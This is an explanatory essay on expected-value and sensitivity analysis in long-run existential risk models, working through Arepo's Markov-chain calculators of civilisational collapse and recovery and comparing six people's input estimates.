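# Sensitivity Analysis and Directional Robustness in Long-Run Existential Risk Models

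## What the models estimate and what it means for a ranking to be robust

A model of long-run existential risk uses numerical inputs and rules to calculate the chance that humanity, or its descendants, will survive into the very distant future. Philosophers, forecasters and charitable funders use such models to compare ways of protecting civilisation, such as whether a given sum does more good spent on preventing human extinction or on preventing a nuclear war that would leave survivors. Much of the interest in these models comes from longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to how their choices affect the far future. The far future could contain so many lives that even a tiny change in the chance of reaching it appears enormously important, but that result depends on inputs that careful people estimate very differently.

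### Expected value, extinction and collapse

The models work with expected value. To find the expected value of an action, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. Losses work the same way, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the formula:

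E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

Here E is a disaster and L is the loss it causes, which is zero if the disaster does not happen. The expected loss is the probability of the disaster times the average loss if it happens. The formula does not specify the size of the loss, and there is no agreed value for the end of humanity.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the field's vocabulary to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covered both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's later definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

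Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition covering only extinction would miss too much. Her other cases include a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a war or pandemic that reduces the survivors to subsistence, after which advanced civilisation never returns. She also notes that people living just after the takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. The same uncertainty applies to a collapse, in which industrial or modern civilisation is lost but some people survive, so recovery remains possible. A collapse might turn out to be a setback of a few centuries or the start of a slow end. To avoid this difficulty, Greaves explores judging an event by how much expected value it destroys.

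Arepo, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that the standard vocabulary steers people towards old rules of thumb and away from expected-value analysis. If every event either is or is not an existential catastrophe, a collapse that cuts humanity's prospects by a third has no natural place. He would rather measure such losses by degree.

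Let V be the value of long-run success, which in Arepo's models means a civilisation spread so widely among the stars that no single disaster could end it. Suppose humanity's chance of success is 0.5 if no disaster strikes soon. Extinction would eliminate the entire expected value of 0.5V. A collapse that lowered the chance of success to 0.35 would reduce expected value by 0.15V. The relative cost of collapse is the second loss divided by the first, or 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. It is 0 if a collapse does no long-run harm and 1 if a collapse is as bad as extinction.

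How much a civilisation loses by dying early also depends on the future it would otherwise have had. A time of perils is a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level. A forum summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* describes a demanding version he examined: the dangerous period lasts fewer than 50 centuries, the risk afterwards stays below 1% per century, and each century is worth more than the one before. Carl Sagan, Bostrom and Ord have all suggested that humanity's wisdom will eventually catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this argument for the hypothesis and two others unconvincing. If he is right, saving civilisation this century is worth a good deal less, because civilisation would still face the dangers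 of the next.

### Why nobody can measure the inputs

Humanity has never gone extinct, and no one could have recorded it if it had. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed and recovered either, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often survivors rebuild, how long they take, or how much the lack of easily mined coal, already burned by their predecessors, hinders them.

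Data can sometimes be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of a large asteroid wiping out a civilisation. Astronomers can survey the sky and count the objects that might hit the Earth, and with enough of this evidence, investigators' estimates no longer depend much on their initial opinions. Econometricians call such a parameter point-identified, because enough data would determine its value. The post contrasts this with disagreements about advanced AI, such as the one between Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the two sides start with different pictures of what they are assessing and more data may not bring them to agree. On AI catastrophe generally, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that there is little empirical evidence and that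 experts often fall back on their best guesses.

A parameter is a number that the modeller feeds into a model, such as the yearly chance of extinction. A parameter is imprecise if the evidence supports a range or set of values rather than a single one. For example, if the evidence supports 0.1 or 0.8 just as well as 0.3 for the relative cost of collapse, that parameter is still imprecise when the modeller enters 0.3. The modeller should enter the range instead.

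### Size, ranking and sign

Inputs like these can be hopeless as evidence for one kind of claim but good enough for another. "This programme is worth 10 units" is a claim about size. "Programme A beats programme B" is a ranking. "Programme A helps" is a claim about sign, which amounts to ranking A above doing nothing.

Take an invented case. Two programmes cost the same. Programme A lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and programme B lowers the chance of collapse by 2 in 10,000. Humanity's chance of long-run success without a disaster is 0.5, as before. With r for the relative cost of collapse, the two programmes are worth:

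A = 0.0001 × 0.5 × V

B = 0.0002 × r × 0.5 × V

| Value of success (V) | Relative cost of collapse (r) | Worth of A | Worth of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 50 | 30 | A |
| 100 million | 0.30 | 5,000 | 3,000 | A |
| 1 million | 0.48 | 50 | 48 | A |
| 1 million | 0.52 | 50 | 52 | B |

Each programme is worth a hundred times more in the second row than in the first, but A still beats B by five to three. Someone who accepts r = 0.30 can therefore rank the two programmes without knowing whether the future is worth a million units or a hundred million. In the last two rows, the programmes are nearly equal, and moving r from 0.48 to 0.52 reverses their order. Ranking them there requires knowing the relative loss from collapse more precisely than anyone could claim to.

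Both programmes help in every row, so the sign of their value is robust here even where the ranking is not. A side effect could also change the sign without changing the ranking. Suppose each programme also raises the chance of collapse by 4 in 10,000. With the inputs of the first row, this reduces each programme's value by 60 units, to −10 for A and −30 for B. A is still better than B, but doing nothing is better than either. Arepo hoped that modelling would reveal real cases of this sort, in which an action lowers the near-term risk of extinction but makes lesser collapses likely enough to reduce humanity's long-run chances.

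The table is a small sensitivity analysis, which is a study of how a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. The value of r at which the two programmes tie, 0.5, is called a switching value. Both are routine in public spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising proposals, tells officials to run a sensitivity analysis and calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. It suggests asking, among other questions, what value would make another shortlisted option more attractive.

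HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) also includes a made-up project called Willow, which has a net value to society of £582,000 on the central forecast. If equipment costs run 20% higher, that value drops to £507,000. At 40% higher it drops to £432,000, about a quarter below the forecast, but the project is still worth doing. The initial investment, planned at £2,000,000, has a switching value of £2,582,000, so it can overrun by 29% before the project's net value reaches zero, if the other costs hold. An official can check whether overruns that large are common, because governments have bought equipment and put up buildings many times before, but a modeller who finds a switching value of 0.5 for the relative cost of collapse has no such record to check.

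A comparison is directionally robust if its sign (which option is better) stays the same across a stated set of inputs, even if the size of the difference varies widely. In the invented case, without the side effect, A's lead over B is directionally robust for every positive V and every r from 0 to 0.45. If the range of r is extended to 0.8, the lead is no longer robust, although the programmes themselves haven't changed. The word "robust" therefore means almost nothing until the modeller has stated the set of inputs, and a modeller can make almost any ranking look robust by choosing narrow enough ranges.

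Robustness depends just as much on which two options are compared. If A beats B across a wide set of inputs, a funder still can't infer how A compares with a third programme, such as one that stockpiles food, whose value may depend on quite different parameters. Making B slightly more effective would also change the switching value, so the test would need to be run again.

### Whether guessed numbers are worth using

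The phrase "directional robustness" comes from a 2024 post by Arepo introducing two calculators that estimate humanity's chance of reaching a secure interstellar future, whether or not civilisation collapses along the way. He called the simpler one a blunt instrument and recommended it for comparing strong differences of opinion and for checking the "directional robustness of certain choices", where the broad direction of someone's assumptions may matter more than precision. He did not define the phrase further. The simpler calculator was also much faster, which makes it easier to rerun with different inputs.

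Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses and warns against taking any single output too seriously. He defends using them because funders already make the same assumptions without stating them. A funder who spends everything on preventing extinction for the sake of the long-run future is acting as if a dollar's chance of averting extinction is higher than its chance of averting a smaller catastrophe multiplied by how bad that catastrophe would be relative to extinction. In Arepo's example, a nuclear war would cut humanity's chance of becoming interstellar by 51%. Someone who thinks they are twice as likely to prevent such a war as to prevent extinction by AI should prefer to work on the war, since 2 × 0.51 is slightly more than 1, even if the war would almost certainly leave survivors. A funder who still prefers to work on AI has to dispute either the 51% or the claim that preventing the war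 is twice as likely.

This is a good argument for writing the numbers down but a weaker one for believing them. It also does not apply to everyone. Arepo himself notes that large funders often split their money between extinction risks and lesser catastrophes, and that it is unclear how far they do this for the sake of the distant future.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. The subtitle of their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes speculation being "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Their worry is that a guess gains authority merely by becoming a number. When a forecaster's hunch appears in a briefing as "3%", the reader can't see how little supports it. A model can make this worse, because correct arithmetic on invented inputs looks a lot like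 research. Pooling many people's guesses may not help either. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor, who cites work by the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock to argue that predictions about events such as the arrival of human-level AI are very far from meeting the conditions under which pooled forecasts are useful.

Governments use assumed figures anyway. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which tells officials how much less weight to give to later benefits, assumes a 1.0% probability of catastrophic risk. This shows that using assumed figures is a respectable practice, but it is little evidence that the practice is sound.

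The more serious defence is that numbers make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a model with explicit numbers lets analysts see which parameter's uncertainty most affects the result and which disagreement between experts matters most. It adds that numbers are easier to refute than words. Flat yearly figures would count against a forecast that damages will rise tenfold, whereas a forecast that they will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any figures. Only part of this applies to long-run survival. Nobody will collect yearly figures on recovery from global collapse, so evidence may never contradict a wrong estimate. But analysts can find the disagreement that matters most without such data. Two people can put their own numbers into the same model and discover that they differ mainly about the relative harm of collapse.

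Lohn responds that analysts without good evidence can express uncertainty in other ways and need not ask experts only for probabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly suggests that when nobody can estimate the final probability precisely, researchers can still ask which interventions remain effective across plausible conditions. The case for directional robustness is strongest here. "Programme A is worth 5,000 units" hides the guesses behind the figure, whereas "A beats B unless a collapse is more than half as bad as extinction" states the most doubtful guess, so critics can challenge it. Calling a ranking robust can still give it false authority if the modeller doesn't report who chose the ranges.

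## A seven-state model of civilisation, step by step

The invented comparison of programmes A and B assumed a value for the relative harm of collapse. Arepo's simple calculator derives one from smaller guesses, such as how likely survivors are to rebuild industry and how likely their descendants are to destroy it again. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, which makes it easy to see how each guess contributes to the answer.

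The calculator is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the current state. Snakes and ladders works this way, since a player on square 40 has the same chances whether she climbed there or slid down. In Arepo's chain, the player is civilisation as a whole. A single move might take ten years or ten thousand, because the simple calculator doesn't model time.

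### The states

Arepo first set out the approach in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, where he argued that most discussions of collapse stop too early, at the question of whether survivors would recover. Survivors who regain modern technology also regain the means of destroying themselves, so more collapses may follow. He wanted to know the chance that humanity would eventually reach the stars, however many collapses came first.

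Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, gave the chain its present form. Civilisation can pass through five states:

- Present time of perils: humanity has been here since 1945, when it developed nuclear weapons. Once it leaves, it can't return.
- Preindustrial: technology has fallen below the level of the first industrial revolution.
- Industrial: technology is comparable to that of the first industrial revolution, but people can't yet do enough damage to knock civilisation back to an earlier state.
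- Future time of perils: civilisation has had a serious setback and has technology that could cause another, but it doesn't yet have several isolated, self-sustaining settlements.
- Multiplanetary: at least two isolated settlements exist, each able to found more if all the others disappeared. The name is a little loose, since a hollowed-out asteroid or an extremely well-maintained bunker system would count.

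The chain ends in one of two final states, extinct or interstellar. A civilisation is interstellar if it has self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems or has made itself permanently safe in some other way. The extinct state includes civilisations that die suddenly, but also those that farm the Earth peacefully until the ageing sun kills them and those that spend their whole existence under a tyranny that never leaves the planet. The model therefore doesn't need separate states for permanent stagnation and permanent dystopia.

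An earlier version of the chain had only one time of perils, plus a "survival" state for people struggling through the first years after a disaster. Arepo dropped the survival state because the researcher Luisa Rodriguez had concluded that humanity would almost certainly get through it. He split the time of perils because a rebuilt civilisation would face different odds from ours. It would have to start from its own equivalent of 1945 and get through its own Cuban missile crisis, with almost none of the fossil fuels we used to build our industry. But it could learn from at least one catastrophe and study the remains of our technology. The user weighs these advantages and disadvantages when choosing the inputs.

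The chain excludes some moves that could happen in reality. For example, an industrial civilisation can't slip back to a preindustrial one. Arepo thinks this is unlikely, and a user who disagrees can raise the chance of extinction from the industrial state to account for slips that end badly. A civilisation also can't settle other worlds without first passing through a time of perils. Arepo puts the chance that dangerous weapons come before such settlements at over 98%.

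### Deriving the chance of success

Let a be the chance that a preindustrial civilisation industrialises before it dies out, and b the chance that an industrial civilisation reaches a future time of perils. From a future time of perils, the chances of the next move are:

- p: collapse to the preindustrial state
- n: collapse to the industrial state
- r: a minor setback that leaves civilisation in a future time of perils
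- m: progress to the multiplanetary state
- i: progress straight to the interstellar state

The remaining probability is the chance of extinction. A multiplanetary civilisation becomes interstellar with probability s. It falls back to a future time of perils with probability q, to the industrial state with probability u, or to the preindustrial state with probability w. The remaining probability is again the chance of extinction.

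Now let f be the chance that a civilisation in a future time of perils eventually becomes interstellar, after any number of further collapses. An industrial civilisation has to reach that state first, so its chance of success is bf. A preindustrial civilisation has to industrialise before that, so its chance is abf. For a multiplanetary civilisation, call the chance g. It succeeds directly with chance s, or it falls back and succeeds later:

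g = s + qf + ubf + wabf

Adding up the possible moves from a future time of perils in the same way gives:

f = i + mg + rf + nbf + pabf

Here f appears on both sides, because a civilisation that collapses may return to exactly the position it started from. Substituting the expression for g and collecting the terms in f gives:

f = (ms + i) / (1 − r − nb − pab − m(q + ub + wab))

The top line is the chance of succeeding without another collapse or setback. In ms, civilisation settles other worlds and then spreads to other stars. In i, it becomes permanently safe in one step, perhaps with the help of a benevolent AI.

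The bottom line starts with 1 and subtracts every route back to a future time of perils:

| Term | Route back |
|---|---|
| r | A minor setback, with no change of state |
| nb | Collapse to the industrial state, then recovery |
| pab | Collapse to the preindustrial state, then industrialisation, then full recovery |
| mq | Settlement of other worlds, then a fall straight back |
| mub | Settlement of other worlds, then a fall to the industrial state and recovery |
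| mwab | Settlement of other worlds, then a fall to the preindustrial state and recovery in two stages |

These subtractions leave the chance that civilisation never returns to this state, because it has either reached the stars or died out. Dividing the numerator by the denominator therefore gives the share of those endings in which it reaches the stars.

The chance of success from the present state is simpler to calculate, because civilisation cannot return to that state. The user multiplies the chance of moving to each possible next state by the chance of success from that state, then adds the products.

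### Arepo's own inputs

Arepo published an early set of inputs with the calculator, and other people's inputs give very different answers. He based his loosely on March 2024 forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters there gave a 70% chance that humans would have a sustainable presence off the Earth by 2100, and a 69% chance that, if the population fell below 400 million this century, it would be above a billion again by 3000. Arepo also listed a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a chance of about 48% that advanced AI would arrive by then and kill more than 95% of people. These two figures are hard to reconcile, and none of the forecasts corresponds exactly to a move in the chain, so he had to use a good deal of judgement to turn them into inputs.

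Each row below gives the chances of the next move from one state.

| From | Extinct | Preindustrial | Industrial | Future perils | Multiplanetary | Interstellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present perils | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Preindustrial | 0.15 | – | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| Industrial | 0.02 | – | – | 0.98 | – | – |
| Future perils | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
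| Multiplanetary | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | – | 0.71 |

The 0.21 in the top row is the chance of a shock that destroys much of modern technology but leaves nuclear arsenals and a good part of industry intact. Humanity would then enter a future time of perils without passing through the lower states. Arepo entered no minor setbacks from future perils, so r is 0.

The formula for f then needs four numbers:

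ms + i = 0.13 × 0.71 + 0.01 = 0.102

nb = 0.42 × 0.98 = 0.412

pab = 0.22 × 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.183

m(q + ub + wab) = 0.13 × (0.25 + 0.01 × 0.98 + 0) = 0.034

So f = 0.102 / (1 − 0.412 − 0.183 − 0.034) = 0.102 / 0.371, which is about 0.275. With these inputs, a civilisation in a future time of perils has a 63% chance of returning to that state later, and it passes through the state 2.7 times on average before it dies out or escapes for good.

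The other states follow quickly. An industrial civilisation has a chance of 0.98 × 0.28 = 0.27, and a preindustrial one has 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23. For a multiplanetary civilisation the sum is 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.78. From the present time of perils it is:

0.05 + 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.21 × 0.28 + 0.14 × 0.27 + 0.07 × 0.23 = 0.52

These match the figures in Arepo's own results. On his inputs, then, humanity has a slightly better than even chance of reaching the stars.

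### The relative cost of collapse

A collapse to the preindustrial state would reduce humanity's chance of success from 0.52 to 0.23, so its relative cost is:

(0.52 − 0.23) / 0.52 = 0.56

If all that matters is the chance of reaching other stars, losing industrial civilisation would be a little more than half as bad as human extinction. The same calculation works for the other states.

| State | Chance of becoming interstellar | Relative cost of moving there now |
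|---|---|---|
| Present perils | 0.52 | 0 |
| Preindustrial | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Industrial | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Future perils | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Multiplanetary | 0.78 | −0.50 |

The negative cost is a gain. Settling other worlds tomorrow would improve humanity's prospects by half as much as extinction would damage them.

A funder can use the relative cost to compare programmes that reduce different risks. Suppose one programme cuts the chance of going straight from the present to extinction from 7% to 6%, and the other outcomes in the top row share the freed percentage point in proportion to their existing chances. The chance of becoming interstellar then rises by 0.56 percentage points. If a second programme makes the same cut to the chance of a preindustrial collapse, the chance of becoming interstellar rises by 0.31 points. That is 0.56 times as much, which matches the relative cost exactly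 because Arepo gave both disasters the same 7% chance. With unequal chances the match would be approximate, though still close as long as both were small.

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, calls these relative costs "units of extinction". He prefers to allow costs above 1, since an event that led to a vast and miserable future could be worse than extinction. In the seven-state chain the relative cost can't go above 1, because a collapse can at worst reduce the chance of success to zero.

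The table also shows why a preindustrial collapse lowers humanity's chances by 0.29. The risk of dying out before technology recovers accounts for only about 0.05. The other 0.25 or so (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding) comes from the poor odds of any civilisation that has to go through a time of perils again. Arepo gives humanity a 46% chance of moving from its present state to a multiplanetary one, but gives each later civilisation in a time of perils only 13%. Changing those two estimates would affect the 0.56 much more than making recovery easier would.

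Yet Arepo found a fairly large literature on whether survivors would rebuild, and very little, if any, on how well a rebuilt civilisation would then do. We have not yet got through even one time of perils, so our history is not proof that the hard part is over once technology returns, but he suspects that people treat it that way.

### The full calculator

The simple calculator gives every future time of perils the same odds, whether it is the second or the twentieth. It also cannot represent a disaster that sets civilisation back only a few years. Arepo built a second, much larger calculator to deal with both problems.

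*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* gives a toy example of why small setbacks might matter. Suppose a time of perils carries a 0.2% risk of collapse each year, and a severe depression sets civilisation back ten years. Those ten extra years reduce the chance of getting through without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would then cut the chance of long-run success by a fifth, the depression reduces humanity's expected long-run value by about 0.4%. That is a tiny loss compared with extinction, but depressions are much more common.

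The full calculator divides each time of perils into "progress years". A progress year is a level of technology, measured by how many years of uninterrupted progress it would take to reach. A civilisation can lose progress years as well as gain them, so its progress year may lag behind the calendar. When Arepo designed the calculator, 78 calendar years had passed since 1945, but he estimated from the history of world economic output that humanity was at about the 70th progress year.

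Each progress year has its own chances of extinction, collapse and settlement beyond the Earth. They follow an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first, then rises steeply and finally levels off. The basic form, in Arepo's draft design, is:

y = 1 / (1 + x^(−A) × e^(−x))

Here x stands for technological progress, e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and A controls how sharply the curve bends. With A at 2, Arepo's usual setting, y is 0.01 when x is 0.1, 0.29 when x is 0.5, 0.73 when x is 1, and 0.97 when x is 2.

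The user then scales the curve to fit a particular danger. For example, a user who thinks the yearly chance of extinction will never exceed 0.5%, and that one unit of x corresponds to a hundred progress years, would get a yearly risk of about 0.15% in year 50 and 0.37% in year 100. The user can also delay the start of the curve and add a constant background risk.

The calculator makes recovery harder after each collapse by stretching the curves. If the stretch is 1.5, the next civilisation takes one and a half times as long as ours to reach a given technology, and the one after that takes 2.25 times as long. Arepo reasons that each civilisation uses up the most accessible resources first. The stretch delays dangerous inventions, but it also delays the means of escape, so a civilisation that already has the weapons has to live with them for longer. He treats the first rebuilt civilisation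 as the pattern for later ones, since it will be the first to find our fossil fuels gone and our technology in ruins.

The model needs a rule for how likely setbacks of different sizes are within a time of perils. Arepo could not settle on one, so he gives three options. The first makes large setbacks extremely rare, which he considers implausibly optimistic. The second makes the likelihood of a setback fall linearly with its size. He considers this implausibly pessimistic because history should then contain many setbacks of several years, whereas world output has almost never lost more than two years' growth at a time. The third averages the other two. He warns that the choice can profoundly affect the result.

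Each new settlement reduces a multiplanetary civilisation's risk of losing everything by a fixed proportion, down to some minimum, while the chance of sending missions to other stars rises along another S-shaped curve.

The model has about 65 parameters. Most of them only set the shapes of the curves, so Arepo recommends adjusting the graphs until they look right. He admits that he doesn't understand all the parameters. He took the default values, as far as he could, from Metaculus forecasts, economic history and a database of published risk estimates. One advantage of progress years is that researchers often state risks and growth rates per year, whereas nobody publishes estimates of the total chance of leaving a time of perils by a particular exit.

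Arepo ran the full calculator on two sets of inputs. In the pessimistic set, which is closer to his best guess, depleted resources leave the world fragile enough for one large shock to bring industry down. The optimistic set represents the view that rebuilding would be fairly easy, at least the first time.

| State | Chance of success, pessimistic | Chance of success, optimistic | Relative cost, pessimistic | Relative cost, optimistic |
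|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present perils | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Preindustrial, first collapse | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Industrial, first collapse | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Multiplanetary, no collapse | 0.57 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −0.03 |

(Rounding explains why some of these relative costs differ slightly from what the chances beside them would give.)

In the full calculator, a preindustrial collapse is 0.44 times as bad as extinction with the pessimistic inputs and 0.17 times as bad with the optimistic ones. The simple calculator gives 0.56. Part of the difference may arise because the full calculator gives the prospects after the first collapse, whereas the simple one gives the prospects after an average collapse, which ought to be worse if resources keep running down. But the inputs differ as well, so the gap doesn't measure how much error the simpler model introduces. Changing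 only the inputs to the full calculator moved the result by 0.27, more than the 0.12 between the pessimistic run and the simple calculator.

The two runs differ widely in the industrial row. Falling back to the technology of the early factories is about a third as bad as extinction in the pessimistic run but hardly matters in the optimistic one.

### What the simple model gains and gives up

The full calculator is slow. While developing it, Arepo timed one run at 153 seconds on a 2019 laptop. That run was capped at 30 civilisations, 1,000 progress years and 20 planets, limits he thought were about the minimum for a reasonable picture. The progress years take up most of the run time, because a civilisation in any one of them might fall back to any earlier one. He guessed that 10,000 progress years might give substantially better results but would take most of a day.

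One way to study uncertain inputs is to draw them at random and run the model thousands of times. The model takes 153 seconds a run, so 10,000 runs would take almost 18 days. A laptop can evaluate the simple formula 10,000 times in less than a second, and a reader can check any result by hand. The formula's inputs also have plain meanings, so two people can argue about whether b should be 0.98 or 0.5 without first agreeing on the sharpness of a curve.

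Because of this simplicity, the inputs are averages, and it is hard to know how to calculate them. Suppose someone thinks the first rebuilt civilisation would have a 20% chance of reaching the stars without a further collapse, and every later one only 5%. The simple calculator accepts a single figure for all of them. If each civilisation has a 63% chance of being followed by another, there will be about 2.7 on average, and the correct figure is 10.5%. If the chance of another is only 30%, the first civilisation gets most of the weight and the correct figure is 15.5%. But the chance of another civilisation depends on the inputs the user is trying to choose. In principle the user should enter a guess, see how many collapses it implies, and then revise the guess, but few people are likely to do this.

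The chain's transition probabilities also don't depend on how a civilisation reached its current state. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* points out that survivors who took 10,000 years to recover might start in a better position than survivors who took 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. A nuclear war might also destroy resources that a pandemic would leave intact. The full calculator counts past collapses, but it doesn't track these differences.

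Neither calculator models advanced AI well. Nuclear weapons could pose a similar threat to every future civilisation, year after year, whereas Arepo expects AI to lead quickly to extinction, lasting safety, or ordinary life with a powerful new tool. A civilisation that survived the introduction of AI would therefore have passed most of the danger. Whether a rebuilt civilisation would face that danger might depend on whether its predecessor collapsed before or after developing AI, but the chain uses the same odds in both cases. Arepo planned to add separate states for civilisations before and after AI but left them out of the first release. In the meantime, users can raise the chance of extinction from the present time of perils. This accounts for the AI risk to our own civilisation, but not for whether later civilisations would still face it.

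By 2025 Arepo had become more critical of his own work. In reply to a commenter who wanted explicit modelling of when preventing other catastrophes should take priority over AI risk, he listed ten things such a comparison would have to cover, including whether a safe AI would stay safe and whether its successor would pose the same problem again. He thought his earlier model helped with only three of the ten: the yearly risk of other catastrophes, the difficulty of recovering from them, and the difficulty of succeeding after recovery. He called it too simple for the question and probably too complicated for practical use. He also accepted that the long-run harm from collapse becomes irrelevant if AI will arrive in not much more than a decade and will either kill everyone or solve all of humanity's other problems.

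Both calculators give every interstellar future the same value V, regardless of how good life in it would be, which makes comparisons easier. Arepo deliberately left quality out because he thought it was a largely separate question and saw no predictable pattern in how values would change from one civilisation to the next. But this choice affects the relative loss from a collapse. If any future reached after a collapse were worth only 80% as much as one reached without it, every path from a preindustrial state would lose a fifth of its value. The present would lose little of its value, because on Arepo's simple inputs about 0.38 of its 0.52 comes from paths that never involve a collapse. The relative loss from a preindustrial collapse would therefore rise from 0.56 to 0.63. It would fall if people who had lived through a collapse built a kinder civilisation than ours.

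## Putting six people's estimates through the same model

Arepo's figure of 0.56 for the relative cost of a preindustrial collapse comes from his estimates alone. When he released the simple calculator, he asked readers to share their inputs and told them they didn't need to do in-depth research first. A public results document now lists his inputs alongside those of five other people. Two of them, Vasco Grilo and Siao Si Looi, had commented on Arepo's work before he posted it. Sjir Hoeijmakers contributed an off-the-cuff assessment, as did two unnamed researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who appear below as Potsdam 1 and Potsdam 2. Names are matched to inputs by the order in which the document lists them.

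The six volunteers' estimates help show how far apart people end up when they all use the same model, and why. With only six volunteers, the estimates are poor evidence of what informed people in general believe.

### Six answers from one chain

The table shows the chain's solution for each set of inputs. All the results except Arepo's are new calculations from the inputs, not published figures. "Recovery" is the chance that a preindustrial civilisation gets back to a time of perils (ab in the earlier notation), and a negative cost is a gain.

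| Inputs | Success from the present | Recovery | Success from future perils | Relative cost of preindustrial collapse | Relative cost of becoming multiplanetary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Potsdam 1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.16 | −0.39 |
| Hoeijmakers | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Arepo | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.50 |
| Looi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
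| Potsdam 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Humanity's chance of reaching the stars varies by a factor of six across these people's estimates, and the relative cost of collapse varies by a factor of almost fifty. The invented programmes A and B were equally good at a relative cost of 0.5, so three of the six people should prefer A and the other three should prefer B.

Someone's overall optimism is a bad guide to how bad their estimates imply a collapse would be. Hoeijmakers and Potsdam 2 give humanity almost the same chance of success, 0.41 and 0.42. Yet a preindustrial collapse would be about a fifth as bad as extinction on Hoeijmakers's inputs, and nearly as bad as extinction on Potsdam 2's.

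To see why, write c for the chance of success from the present. The chance after a preindustrial collapse is abf (recovery times success from future perils), so:

relative cost = 1 − ab × (f / c)

The fraction f / c compares a rebuilt civilisation's prospects with ours. Hoeijmakers puts it at 0.99, which means that rebuilding would restore almost all of humanity's prospects. For Potsdam 2 it is 0.07. That researcher thinks survivors have an even chance of recovering, but that recovery would be worth very little.

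The formula also shows that Arepo and Looi agree mostly by luck. Their relative costs, 0.56 and 0.59, are close enough that a funder might take "a bit more than half as bad as extinction" for common ground. But Looi entered the same odds for the present time of perils as for future ones, so f / c is 1 and Looi's figure comes entirely from the chance that survivors never rebuild. Arepo thinks survivors probably would rebuild but would then face much worse odds than we do. If recovery were certain, Looi's figure would fall to zero and Arepo's only to 0.43. If Arepo instead adopted Looi's view of recovery and kept his other estimates, his figure would rise to 0.83, so agreeing on another input would move their answers further apart.

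Arepo expected people who are pessimistic about recovery, or about getting through a time of perils, to find collapse worse relative to extinction. The six sets of estimates fit this. In the table, the chance of success from future perils falls with each row as collapse becomes worse relative to extinction. But there are only six sets, and Looi's figure for how bad collapse is comes from a different source, so the pattern is only a reason to look for it elsewhere.

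### A direction that fails

Settling other worlds improves humanity's chance of success in five of the sets, though by almost nothing in Grilo's, where there is hardly any room for improvement. With Potsdam 2's inputs, it reduces the chance from 0.42 to 0.26.

The arithmetic is short. Potsdam 2 gives humanity a 39% chance of going straight from the present to lasting security, a 10% chance of becoming multiplanetary, a 40% chance of a preindustrial collapse and an 11% chance of extinction. A multiplanetary civilisation has a 24% chance of becoming interstellar and otherwise falls back to a future time of perils, where its chance is only 0.03. Then:

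Multiplanetary: 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.03 = 0.26

Present: 0.39 + 0.10 × 0.26 + 0.40 × 0.015 = 0.42

Nearly all of the present's 0.42 comes from the direct route, and a civilisation that has settled Mars can no longer take it. It's hard to know whether the researcher believes this. Arepo thinks the direct route only makes sense if it involves a benevolent AI, and it isn't obvious why such an AI couldn't rescue a civilisation that already had a colony or two. A user who agrees has to include that possibility in the chance of becoming interstellar from the multiplanetary state, because the calculator won't carry it over. Raising that entry from 0.24 to 0.42, and lowering the chance of falling back by the same amount, would make settlement beneficial again.

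Settling space improves our prospects under five of the six sets of estimates, so the claim that it does is not directionally robust. The exception may be a considered view or a mistake in filling in the form. Anyone who wants to rely on the direction would do better to ask that researcher which it was than to go with the majority.

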